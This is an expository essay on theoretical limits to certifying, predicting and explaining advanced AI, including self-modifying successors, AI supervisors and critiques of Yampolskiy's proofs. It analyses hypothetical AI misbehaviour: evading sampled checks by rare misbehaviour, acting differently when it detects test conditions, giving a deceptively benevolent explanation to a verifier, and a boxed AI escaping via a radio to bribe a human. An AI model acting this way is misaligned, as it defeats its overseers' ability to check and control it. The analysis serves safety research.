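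The point about interpreters is a good warning to anyone who relies on a list of approved tools. But in the model, whether a program is dangerous depends only on what it computes, not on what it can affect. A request to run a virus on a sealed-off test computer would count as dangerous, although the virus could do no damage there. The theorem therefore doesn't address preventing harm by limiting what an interpreter can affect.

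### All finite machines at once

Gumbau Mezquita, whose June 2026 paper is the most ambitious in this group, argues that Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty. His first result, for systems that don't change, is that no procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and within a reasonable time. For programs with unlimited inputs, this follows from Rice's theorem, so it applies to procedures meant to work for every program. For finite machines, he uses a theorem that the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

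A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations among them, such as the people in a queue and the relation "is ahead of". First-order logic describes structures with words like "every", "some", "and" and "not". For example, "someone is last" is true of every finite queue but not of an endless one. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in all finite structures.

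The proof uses the halting problem again. For any Turing machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M, from start to halt, on a grid of moments and tape cells. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if M halts, so the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures if and only if M never halts. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore let us list every machine that never halts. We could then solve the halting problem by running a machine while checking whether it appears on the list.

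Gumbau Mezquita takes the structures to be possible hardware configurations, so that no algorithm can certify every safety property that holds on finite hardware of all sizes. He grants that an exhaustive search would settle the question for one fixed configuration. This concedes a lot, because people who want to switch on a machine need to know about that machine. He replies that a self-improving AI may move to other hardware. But if its makers can limit the hardware's size, only finitely many configurations remain. Even without a limit, a particular property can have a proof that covers every size, just as we can prove that every finite queue of people has a last person, however long it is.

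### Machines that rewrite themselves

Self-modification is the harder case, since a proof about a program may not apply after the program rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. He proves that for certain rules, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program and its next version are both safe or both unsafe.

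He then draws two conclusions about programs already known to be safe, neither of which follows from the theorem. The first is that no algorithm can tell whether such a program will be safe after its next rewrite. The second is that permanent certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it does.

His own example is a counterexample to the first. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer on every input, and the rule produces a program that gives no answer on any input except 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe at the first rewrite, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them.

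A different example supports a weaker version of the claim. Call a program safe if it answers input 0 with an even number, and let each new version treat input n as the old version treated n + 1. Take a program that answers 0 on input 0, but on input 1 runs some Turing machine T and answers 0 only if T halts. This program is safe now, and its next version will be safe if and only if T halts. So for this rewriting rule, no algorithm can predict, for every program that is safe now, whether its next version will be safe.

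The same rule refutes the second conclusion. Suppose a program doubles its input, and each new version adds 2 to every output of the version before it. No two versions behave alike, so the system never stops changing, yet every version outputs an even number for input 0. A one-line proof certifies all of them. Real self-improvement would be far harder to analyse, but the claim was that certification is impossible in principle for anything that keeps changing.

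Gumbau Mezquita himself observes that the theorem may not apply if a machine can make only a small, fixed set of changes. Another option is to allow any change that comes with a proof. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will improve its results. The design could also require a proof that the rewrite is safe. If the machine failed to find a proof for a safe and useful rewrite, it would keep its current code.

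In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described another obstacle for a machine of this kind. It comes from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let F be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let S be any sentence. If F proves "if F proves S, then S is true", then F also proves S. A consistent system can therefore prove its own reliability only on sentences that it already proves.

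Suppose a machine acts only when F proves that the action is safe, and it is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out each of the successor's future actions, so it would like to reason in general terms:

1. The successor will act only if F proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever F proves is true.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The second step requires F to prove, for every sentence, that if F proves the sentence, then the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, F would then prove every sentence, including "0 = 1" and "it is safe to poison the water supply". If F is consistent, the machine can't take that step. It may be able to approve a successor that relies on a weaker system than F, but that successor could then only approve a replacement that relies on a still weaker one, so the systems would get weaker with each generation.

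Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented this as an open problem and suggested partial workarounds. The problem blocks one natural argument for trusting a successor, but other arguments remain. For example, the makers could keep the proof checker fixed and let the machine rewrite only the parts that make plans and search for proofs. Every action would still need a proof that the original checker accepted, so the machine would not have to approve its successor's reasoning in advance. The drawback is that the checker and the formal system would never improve.

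Some researchers hope to have one AI check another. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this leads to a regress, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI that rewrites itself, and so needs its own supervisor. He concludes that the last supervisor is always uncertified, however many are added. His theorem assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself in a way that can destroy safety. It also treats the reliability of each particular supervisor as undecidable, but undecidability applies only to a whole class of programs.

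His reason for demanding such powerful supervisors is that a weaker one would see only part of what the machine does. If a supervisor tests version t of the machine on the inputs from 0 to t, every version can pass its tests and still fail on input t + 1. This is true of testing, but a supervisor that reads code can learn about infinitely many inputs at once, as we did with the doubling program. If the machine has to supply the proofs, the supervisor can be a short, fixed program that checks them, and people can inspect that program themselves. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the machine would then be unable to take safe actions whose proofs were too long. That would make the machine less useful, perhaps much less, but it doesn't restart the regress.

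### Decidable but too slow

Real computers have limited memory, so the obstacle to checking them is the number of possible states, not undecidability. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it runs without outside input, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a checker can in principle determine everything it will ever do by simulating it for long enough. This method is infeasible even for 1,000 bits of memory, because the number of states has 302 digits.

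Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as n³. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results on how far verification is from tractable. For example, *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) finds that checking alignment over all inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without loops, and undecidable for Turing-complete systems. The table lists some of these results alongside one from Franco and Gershenson.

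| What people want to check | Difficulty | At least as hard as |
|---|---|---|
| A simple property of a ReLU network, a common kind of neural network | NP-complete | Any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly |
| Whether an agent with limited memory and running time ever requests a dangerous program | PSPACE-complete | Any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
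| A simple property of a simplified transformer, the kind of network behind language models | EXPSPACE-complete | Any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory |
| A non-trivial alignment property of any Turing-complete system | Undecidable | The halting problem |

Gumbau Mezquita describes a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable all at once. For finite machines, this assumes that some PSPACE problems are intractable, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The trilemma also applies to verifiers that must handle every specification a rich logical language can express, and he notes that many of these may be easy to verify. The checker for loops avoids the trilemma by giving up completeness.

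Großmann stresses that all the entries in the table describe the worst case. Worst-case difficulty can matter little in practice, as another of his examples, model checking, shows. Model checking tests whether a system obeys rules such as "every request eventually gets an answer". For a standard language of such rules, the problem is PSPACE-complete, but engineers have used model checkers on chips and communication protocols for decades. They choose designs and rules that the tools can handle.

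Franco and Gershenson also give an exact figure for how many observations a checker may need if it can only watch what an agent does in various situations, without reading its code. If the agent remembers its last L results and each is a number from 0 to B, the figure is (B + 1)^L + L − 1. For 100 results that are each 0 or 1, this is about 10^30. Their proof uses an agent that passes through every possible memory and never makes a dangerous request, which anyone reading its code would see at once. Other agents are hard to check even with the code, which is why the problem is PSPACE-complete, but the figure of 10^30 results from the checker's inability to read the code.

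Some claims about running time have recently lost their support. They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI had released a refutation in October 2026, found by its AI and accompanied by a computer-checked proof. Anthropic released its own that month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. A 2^o(n) running time grows more slowly than any true exponential, but it may still grow faster than any polynomial, as 2^√n does.

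Any argument that used the hypothesis to show that verifying a network takes exponential time now needs another basis. NP-hardness is unaffected, because it compares the difficulty of problems and does not set a running time. It is still unknown whether NP-hard problems have polynomial algorithms. The undecidability theorems never depended on the hypothesis, and neither did the figure for checkers that can't read code or Pérez-Acle's proof that an always-correct checker must sometimes work for about as long as the program it judges may run.

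A problem can be intractable without requiring exponential time. Gumbau Mezquita writes that some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure if P differs from PSPACE, that is, if some PSPACE problems can't be solved in polynomial time. That assumption rules out only polynomial procedures. Similarly, Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, depicts the computation needed for verification as growing exponentially with an AI's capability, but the paper's result that verification is coNP-complete (the mirror image of NP-complete) would not be enough to show this.

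One way to make checking practical is to accept a weaker guarantee. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs an agent that ranks deference to humans above its other aims. An attacker might modify such an agent, and Nayebi proves, with a reduction like HaltHarm, that no algorithm can tell for every modified agent whether it will ever misbehave. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to limit themselves to agents they can check completely, and proposes checking only a limited number of steps, which a randomised algorithm is supposed to do quickly.

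As stated, this claim is too strong, because it requires the chance of misbehaviour within those steps to be exactly zero. An agent could choose random values for the variables in a 3-SAT problem and misbehave only if those values satisfied all the conditions. To show that the chance is zero, a checker would have to show that the problem has no solution, and nobody knows a fast way to do that in general.

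Repeated trials can provide weaker evidence. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, the chance that 10,000 independent runs show no misbehavior is about 1 in 22,000. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of a billion would almost certainly pass, and so would one that misbehaves only after the checked steps are over. Nayebi had already argued, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (a 2025 preprint, published in 2026), that samples will miss rare disasters when the range of situations is large. The paper recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where a failure would do the most damage, instead of spreading it evenly.

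## Does greater intelligence make a machine's actions unpredictable?

Undecidability affects checks on unintelligent programs as much as checks on intelligent ones, but another of Yampolskiy's arguments depends on intelligence itself. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. He used the same proof a year later in *On Controllability of AI*, as part of his case that people cannot control a superintelligence.

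### The proof

The proof takes up one short paragraph. It starts by supposing that prediction is possible and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Anyone who can accurately predict its decisions can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. By definition, no person is as smart as a superintelligence.
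5. So no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

The idea is most convincing in chess. If you knew where a chess program would move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play as well as it does.

But suppose a beginner has a copy of the program and runs it on a faster computer. The beginner can now predict every move (as long as the copy uses the same random numbers, if there are any) and can make the same moves, but is still a beginner. So line 3 is false. Line 4 is only about people, so it doesn't help to say that the beginner and the copy together are as good as the program. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the forum LessWrong that gives the same chess argument, avoids this problem by limiting the argument to prediction "without machine aid".

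A game theory theorem in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) also depends mainly on whether a person knows the machine's strategy. According to the theorem, a machine can't outperform a person in every game if the person knows its strategy, responds rationally, and makes choices that the machine can't control or foresee. If the person doesn't know the strategy, they have to act on beliefs about it that may be wrong, so the machine may be superhuman.

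Running a copy of a superintelligence would be much harder than running a copy of a chess program. The copy would need the same inputs as the original, which come from a world that nobody can duplicate, and people would have to contain the copy too. These are good practical reasons to doubt that anyone could predict a superintelligence this way, but they aren't part of the proof.

Line 3 also omits the distinction between matching a superintelligence in one field and matching it in all of them. Someone who matched its every decision in chess would equal it at chess but might be hopeless at everything else. In noughts and crosses, ordinary people can work out which moves a perfect player might make, because they can play perfectly themselves.

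Even if every line of the proof were true, its conclusion would be modest. A person would contradict the definition of superintelligence only by predicting all or nearly all of its decisions, so the proof still allows someone to predict many of them. Yampolskiy accepts that people may predict decisions better than chance, and Brcic and Yampolskiy concede that the proof doesn't rule out imperfect predictions precise enough to be useful. They ask how much predictability is enough, which is the right question for safety.

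### Predicting a stronger player

Chess provides some evidence of how well people can predict a player much better than themselves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, compared the choices of the chess program Stockfish with the moves people made in online games. The strongest version they tested chose the same move as players rated 1900 (well above average) in 41% of positions, and the same move as players rated 1100 (well below average) in about 36%. So a weak player who guessed that Stockfish would make the same move as them would be right more than a third of the time. Many of those positions are easy because they have one obvious move, such as recapturing a piece.

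Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used much harder positions. They looked inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, for ideas missing from human games, and picked positions that illustrated them. Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best move in 12 to 16 positions each, then studied AlphaZero's analysis and tried the same number of new positions based on the same ideas. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

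| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In total, the grandmasters matched AlphaZero in 13 of 52 positions before and 24 of 52 after. The numbers are small, there was no comparison group, and the fourth player improved by only one position. Still, the results suggest that people can get better at anticipating a stronger player without becoming its equal. The grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, so a person can evidently think of a machine's decision without being inclined to make it.

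### Less sure of the moves, more sure of the result

Vinge's principle is that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Vinge came across this problem as a novelist, long before his 1993 talk, when he wanted to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected an attempt at a similar story with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

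People can still be confident about where those moves will lead. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win and was good at winning. *Vingean uncertainty*, another LessWrong entry, is named for the state of mind in which we become less sure of an agent's actions and more sure of their outcome as the agent gets smarter.

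The entry illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities we would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. Our expectations about the next move are the same for both players, but we expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move we thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength we missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably just bad.

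Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the amount by which an observation changes someone's beliefs. When we observe exactly what happened, the surprise in bits is −log₂ p, where p is the probability we had given to that event. Suppose a chess engine has thirty legal moves and we think them equally likely. Whichever it makes, our surprise is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, and forty such moves would add up to almost 200 bits. But if we were 99% sure that the engine would win, our surprise at its victory would be only −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.015 bits.

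A weak player whose own choice is right 36% of the time could reduce the average surprise a little, to about 4.1 bits per move, by giving that choice a 36% probability and dividing the rest evenly among the other 29 moves.

Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rough guide, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the machine. This can't be right in general, because an engine that picked one of the thirty moves at random would surprise us by 4.9 bits every time and still play terribly.

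A machine also doesn't need to be smarter than people to be hard to predict. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a less capable AI can surprise us by searching among options that people find hard to handle. Skill can even make a player easier to predict. When only one move wins, a strong player will make it, while a beginner might do almost anything. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that their programs generally predicted people's good moves better than their bad ones.

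In an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky compared Kasparov with a friend who drives you to the airport through an unfamiliar city. You can't predict a single turn, but you can predict that you will arrive. A reader replied that this is how any control system works. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you know what the temperature will be but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader was right that it is common for a result to be predictable when the actions leading to it are not, and that this requires no great intelligence. In all these cases, we can predict the result because the person or device keeps taking actions that bring it about.

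### Processes with no short cut

Yampolskiy also appeals to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if the fastest way to find its state after a million steps is to work through all million. If a superintelligence were irreducible, running it would be the fastest way to find out exactly what it would do.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that irreducible processes can still be partly predictable. They studied cellular automata, each of which is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

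The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to describe each automaton more coarsely, by treating a block of cells as one cell and several steps as one step. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Under rule 146, for example, the cells look random, but the behaviour is simple if we look only at every third step and note only which blocks of three cells are full of 1s. A block is full exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were full three steps earlier, so full regions shrink steadily from their edges. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether they had failed on the other 16 rules because of limited computing power or for some deeper reason.

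Their most relevant example is rule 110, which can carry out any computation and is known to be irreducible. Under this rule, a cell becomes 0 if it and its neighbours read 000, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes 1. Nobody can foresee everything the automaton will do without running it, but we can prove that it will never produce the pattern 01010. Suppose that it did, and consider the three cells that produced the middle 0:

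- If they were 000, the 1 to its left came from 000 or 100, but both of these give 0.
- If they were 111, the 1 to its left came from 011, because 111 gives 0. The 0 at the left end then came from 001 or 101, but both of these give 1.
- If they were 100, the 1 to its right came from 001, because 000 gives 0. The 0 at the right end then came from 010 or 011, but both of these give 1.

So 01010 can be present at the start but never appears later, whatever the automaton computes. Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that this prediction is trivial, and nobody has a reason to care about the pattern. The example shows only that irreducibility doesn't rule out a proof that a system will never do a certain thing. *Prediction* (2010) notes that the hard part, for a complex system, is finding a level of description that allows useful predictions.

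### "It will never do X"

People who want a safe machine mostly need to predict what it won't do. For example, they need to know that a machine doing medical research will never release a dangerous virus, whichever experiments it runs. Such a prediction rules out one action and leaves the others open, so it doesn't enable anyone to choose as well as the machine does. Knowing that Stockfish will never move a rook diagonally doesn't enable us to play like Stockfish. Yudkowsky gives the example of a novice who can't imagine every move a chess program might make, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board.

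Line 2 of Yampolskiy's proof is false for predictions like these, so the proof does not apply to them. A machine could be completely safe even if nobody could foresee which safe action it would choose, so his conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" does not follow.

His better argument is about how a machine reaches its goals. He writes that there are infinitely many ways to bring about any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. Knowing that a machine will succeed therefore doesn't tell you whether it will act safely, just as knowing that a friend will drive you to the airport doesn't tell you whether your friend will jump red lights. But you probably do know that your friend won't drive along the pavement to save time, even if you don't know the route, because you know your friend's character. Whether people could know a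 superintelligence that well is a serious question, but the difference in intelligence doesn't settle it.

### Options nobody has imagined

A defender of Yampolskiy could reply that people can only forbid actions they have thought of. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. It is strongly uncontainable if it also knows facts we don't and can use them to form successful plans that we wouldn't recognise as successful even if we saw them.

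The LessWrong entry *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone from the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool their houses. That person might suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. They wouldn't think of an air conditioner, and a blueprint wouldn't convince them that it worked, because they know nothing about electricity or how pressure affects temperature.

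This is a stronger argument than the proof. Our tenth-century forecaster could still predict that the house would be cool and that the owner wouldn't burn it down to get rid of the heat, because these depend on what the owner wants. But the forecaster couldn't have predicted that chemicals used in air conditioners would damage the ozone layer, which even the engineers who introduced them around 1930 didn't foresee. A superintelligence could likewise do harm in a way that nobody had thought to forbid, even if it meant well, and it could look for such ways if it meant harm.

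How much this matters depends on the domain. Chemists know enough to be confident that no intelligence, however great, could turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. We understand human psychology much less well, and people keep discovering surprising ways to manipulate one another, so it would be unwise to assume we know every way a machine could persuade its guards.

Even in a simple domain, knowing the rules is enough to predict the outcome only if the machine can't act outside that domain. Yudkowsky imagines a machine playing noughts and crosses against a competent human, where the best it can do within the game is draw. It uses its own transistors as a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

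The entry *Strong uncontainability* leaves open how confident anyone could reasonably be of having contained an AI in a sealed-off computer without rich channels of communication, and whether the figure would be nearer 20% or 80%. The answer depends on physics and engineering.

### When the predictable outcome is bad

Vinge thought the arrival of superintelligence would make the future unknowable. Bostrom disagreed in a 1998 comment that Yampolskiy quotes. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and to arrange the matter it reached into whatever structures it valued most. To predict the result, people would mainly need to know its values, which he thought its makers could influence.

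In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that they can't predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish but can easily predict that it would beat them. They argue that smarter AIs will likewise be harder to predict in detail but more certain to reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". If a superintelligence wanted something incompatible with human survival, we could expect it to succeed without knowing how.

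This kind of prediction requires knowing the machine's goal as well as being confident in its ability. Yudkowsky could predict that he would arrive at the airport only because he knew that his friend wanted him to catch the flight. If he had been wrong about that and his friend had wanted to take him somewhere else, a better driver would have been more likely to do so.

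## Must some of a superintelligence's decisions be beyond explanation?

Asking a machine to explain its decisions is one way to learn its goals. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that this must sometimes fail, for two reasons. The first, which he calls unexplainability, is that certain decisions cannot be given an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that no human can completely understand a 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. The definitions overlap, but he defends unexplainability by the size of the machine and incomprehensibility by the limits of its audience. As in his argument about control, he exempts simple programs and concentrates on a superintelligence, here one acting in new and unrestricted domains.

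### A refused mortgage

Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. If it refuses someone, the lender could hand over all hundred facts and all the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it combines the facts. That explanation would be accurate, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. The lender could instead name the one or two most important facts. The applicant could follow that, but the other facts also contributed, and a decision based on those facts alone might have gone the other way.

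Yampolskiy compares explanation with lossless compression to argue that no cleverer summary would do better. Lossless compression shortens a file so that a computer can restore the original exactly. He represents a decision as an integer that encodes the data and the model behind it. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the model but keep all the information relevant to the decision, and no method can shorten every integer without losing information.

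The last point is a theorem that we can prove by counting. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits. To shorten one by 10 bits or more, we have to replace it with a string of at most 990 bits, and there are only 2^991 − 1 of those, including the empty one. Two originals can't share a replacement, because we couldn't tell which one to restore. So any given method can shorten less than 2^991 / 2^1000, or 1 in 512, of the strings by 10 bits or more. The same limit holds for strings of any other length.

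This theorem is about all strings, and nearly all strings look like the results of coin tosses, but a trained model's decisions don't. If the hundred facts about an applicant are all answers to yes-or-no questions, there are 2^100 possible applicants, so a complete list of the network's decisions would be about 10^30 bits long. A network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each produces the whole list from 160,000 bits, so the network is itself a compressed description of its decisions.

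Yampolskiy could reply that the network is what needs explaining, and that there may be no smaller network that makes exactly the same decisions. That may well be true, but an explanation doesn't have to be a copy of the network, and his reply would show only that nobody can give a shorter copy.

Length is also a poor guide to how hard something is to understand. A list of a thousand random lottery numbers is incompressible, but it contains nothing to understand. Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine from the busy beaver search, can be described in one line, yet nobody knows whether it halts. Yampolskiy himself quotes a 1998 paper by Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, who warn that the usual measure of compressibility captures how much information a string contains, not how hard it is to understand.

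### Why this rather than that?

The philosopher Peter Lipton once asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor, and the boy said that he was full. That explained why he threw the food instead of eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it instead of leaving it on his plate. Lipton argued that many requests for explanation are contrastive, meaning that the person asking wants to know why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative. A good answer gives a difference between the two cases and can leave out everything they have in common.

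The refused applicant probably wants to know why the answer was no rather than yes. Suppose the network gives each applicant a score, the lender approves scores of 600 or more, and this applicant scored 594. The lender runs the network again with 3,000 more in income and all other data unchanged, and the score is 601. So the lender can tell the applicant, "With 3,000 more income, you would have got the loan." This statement is short, anyone can understand it, and it is exactly true of the network, even though the other 99 facts also helped to produce the score of 594. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that people affected by automated decisions should receive explanations of this kind.

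Yampolskiy's mortgage dilemma therefore depends on treating an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. He does the same in his example of a five-year-old who asks where babies come from. The child might be told that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join together, or that a stork brings the baby. The first answer leaves out DNA and the second is false, but Yampolskiy's paper presents both as examples of what we resort to when the listener can't follow the full explanation.

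Contrastive explanations have limits. The statement about income doesn't tell the applicant what would happen with 10,000 more, because a network can refuse a richer applicant after approving a poorer one. The statement also covers only one decision, whereas people worried about a superintelligence want to know about decisions it hasn't made yet. And if a machine recommended one drug over another because of a property no chemist had thought of, its explanation might be a single sentence that nobody could understand.

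### Picking the flattering explanation

A single decision usually has many true contrastive explanations. Suppose a rejected loan applicant would have been approved with either a higher income or a different postcode. A lender that didn't want to admit to discriminating by neighbourhood could mention only the income.

Brcic and Yampolskiy develop this worry into what they call the unfairness of explainability. They imagine a decision-maker, an explainer and a verifier who can veto the decision. Unless the verifier gets a full record of the computation, several simpler explanations will fit what it observes, and it can't tell which is right. A dishonest decision-maker can therefore choose a harmful decision for which a benevolent explanation is available. Brcic and Yampolskiy sketch a proof that the decision-maker gains more from this deception the better it models the verifier, and suggest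 that the danger grows with the gap in complexity between the explanation and the actual computation.

But their verifier is unusually passive. A regulator with access to the lender's network could change the postcode, rerun the network and discover what the lender had left out. People might do the same with a superintelligence by rerunning it on altered records of what it had observed. This would be harder, because the superintelligence might notice that the records looked artificial and behave differently.

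An explanation can also be false without being dishonest. Yampolskiy cites experiments on patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of their brains. In the best-known case, from the 1970s, the researchers showed a chicken's foot to the left half, which controls speech, and a snow scene to the right half. The patient's left hand, which the right half controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. The half that controls speech had not seen the snow, and when the researchers asked him why he chose the shovel, he said you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

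Yampolskiy takes such cases as evidence that unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex intelligence. But this choice had an accurate and comprehensible explanation. The right half of the patient's brain had seen snow, which the experimenters knew even though the patient didn't. The case is a good reason not to rely on a machine's reports about itself, and it also suggests that outsiders can sometimes explain its decisions better than it can.

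### Proofs, finite minds and an IQ of 250

Yampolskiy's argument for incomprehensibility starts from the idea that an ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it was correct. A chess program that sacrifices its queen could explain the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. Since proofs can be arbitrarily long, so can explanations, and some would be too long for anyone to read.

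The length of the chess proof depends on the position. The opponent replies 11 times before the mate. If the opponent has only one legal reply each time, the proof is a single line of play. With two replies each time it has 2,048 lines, and with ten it has 100 billion. So some correct decisions surely have proofs that nobody could read in full, although players would usually be satisfied with an idea, such as that the king can't get out of the corner.

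But a proof that a decision was right is different from an explanation of why the machine made it. An engineer investigating an accident wants to know why the machine made a wrong decision, which nobody can prove was correct. Yampolskiy himself concludes that investigating failures is a main reason for wanting explanations. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark incomprehensibility, like unexplainability, as unproven because the argument for it assumes that explanations are proofs. They add that the argument defines understanding only vaguely, as checking proofs, and never specifies how to measure accuracy.

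Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that if an algorithm can list a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from them. He maps decisions onto mathematical conjectures and explanations onto proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He admits that the mapping need not preserve meaning, but if it doesn't, we can't conclude anything about a decision from the lack of a proof for the conjecture. If a machine reached its decision by a finite computation, a list of the steps is a proof that this machine, with this input, decides as it did. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such a list, though it may be far too long to read.

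Another argument starts from the finite number of possible states a human mind has. There are infinitely many possible minds, and some have far more states than ours, so we can't have a separate state of mind for each of theirs. Yampolskiy concludes that we could never fully understand them. But a counter with enough digits also has more states than a human brain, and anyone can understand it completely because all it does is add 1. Whether we can understand a machine depends on whether its states follow a pattern that we can grasp.

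The remaining argument, from the difference in cognitive ability, is the most plausible. Yampolskiy observes that universities expect more ability from students of harder subjects. On the quantitative section of the GRE, an American admissions test, applicants in the mathematical sciences average 163 and applicants in history 148. He expects people to be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above about 250, since nobody has ever scored that high.

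An IQ of 250 means little as a threshold. An IQ score measures how a person compares with other people, and on the usual scale 250 is ten standard deviations above the average. If scores followed a bell curve exactly, fewer than one person in 10^22 would score that high, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived. So no evidence could link a particular concept to an IQ of 250. The GRE averages aren't evidence of a barrier either, because they reflect who applies to study a subject, not who could learn it.

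Still, there may be ideas that no human could learn. People get around their small short-term memories, which Yampolskiy puts at about seven items, by using paper, notation, computers and help from other people. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves also learned some of its ideas. But nobody has shown that such aids would let people understand everything a superintelligence might think of, and it would be surprising if they did.

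### Charlesworth's theorem

Yampolskiy also draws support from a theorem that the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth first published in 2006. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, introduces it with a game between a person and a program S. Both receive the text of another program and try to determine whether it halts, but either may decline to answer. Suppose the person understands S well enough to prove, for every such question, whether S will answer incorrectly and, if S answers, what its answer is.

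We can then write a program called CheckMate that works like G in the proof about halting: it uses S's method to find out whether it will itself halt, and then does the opposite. There are two possibilities:

- S gives an answer. The answer is wrong, and the person can prove this, so they know that the opposite is true.
- S never gives an answer. Then CheckMate waits forever. The person can prove that S doesn't give a wrong answer, and since any answer would be wrong, they can work out that there is none and that CheckMate never halts.

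In both cases the person settles a question that S does not. So nobody can understand a program this well if it correctly settles every halting question that they can settle. This applies to a program that perfectly simulates the person, and to a superintelligence at least as good as people at these questions.

Charlesworth's full proof replaces the person with a precise mathematical model. The proof allows the person to make mistakes, as long as they are right about S, which makes it more relevant to people than Gödel's theorem. In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, Charlesworth (2019) points out that Gödel's theorem could apply to human reasoning only if people never contradicted themselves, because in the logic the theorem describes, a single contradiction lets you prove everything. Real people are much less reliable than that. In some experiments on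 estimating magnitudes, a third of the participants were wrong by roughly 30,000%.

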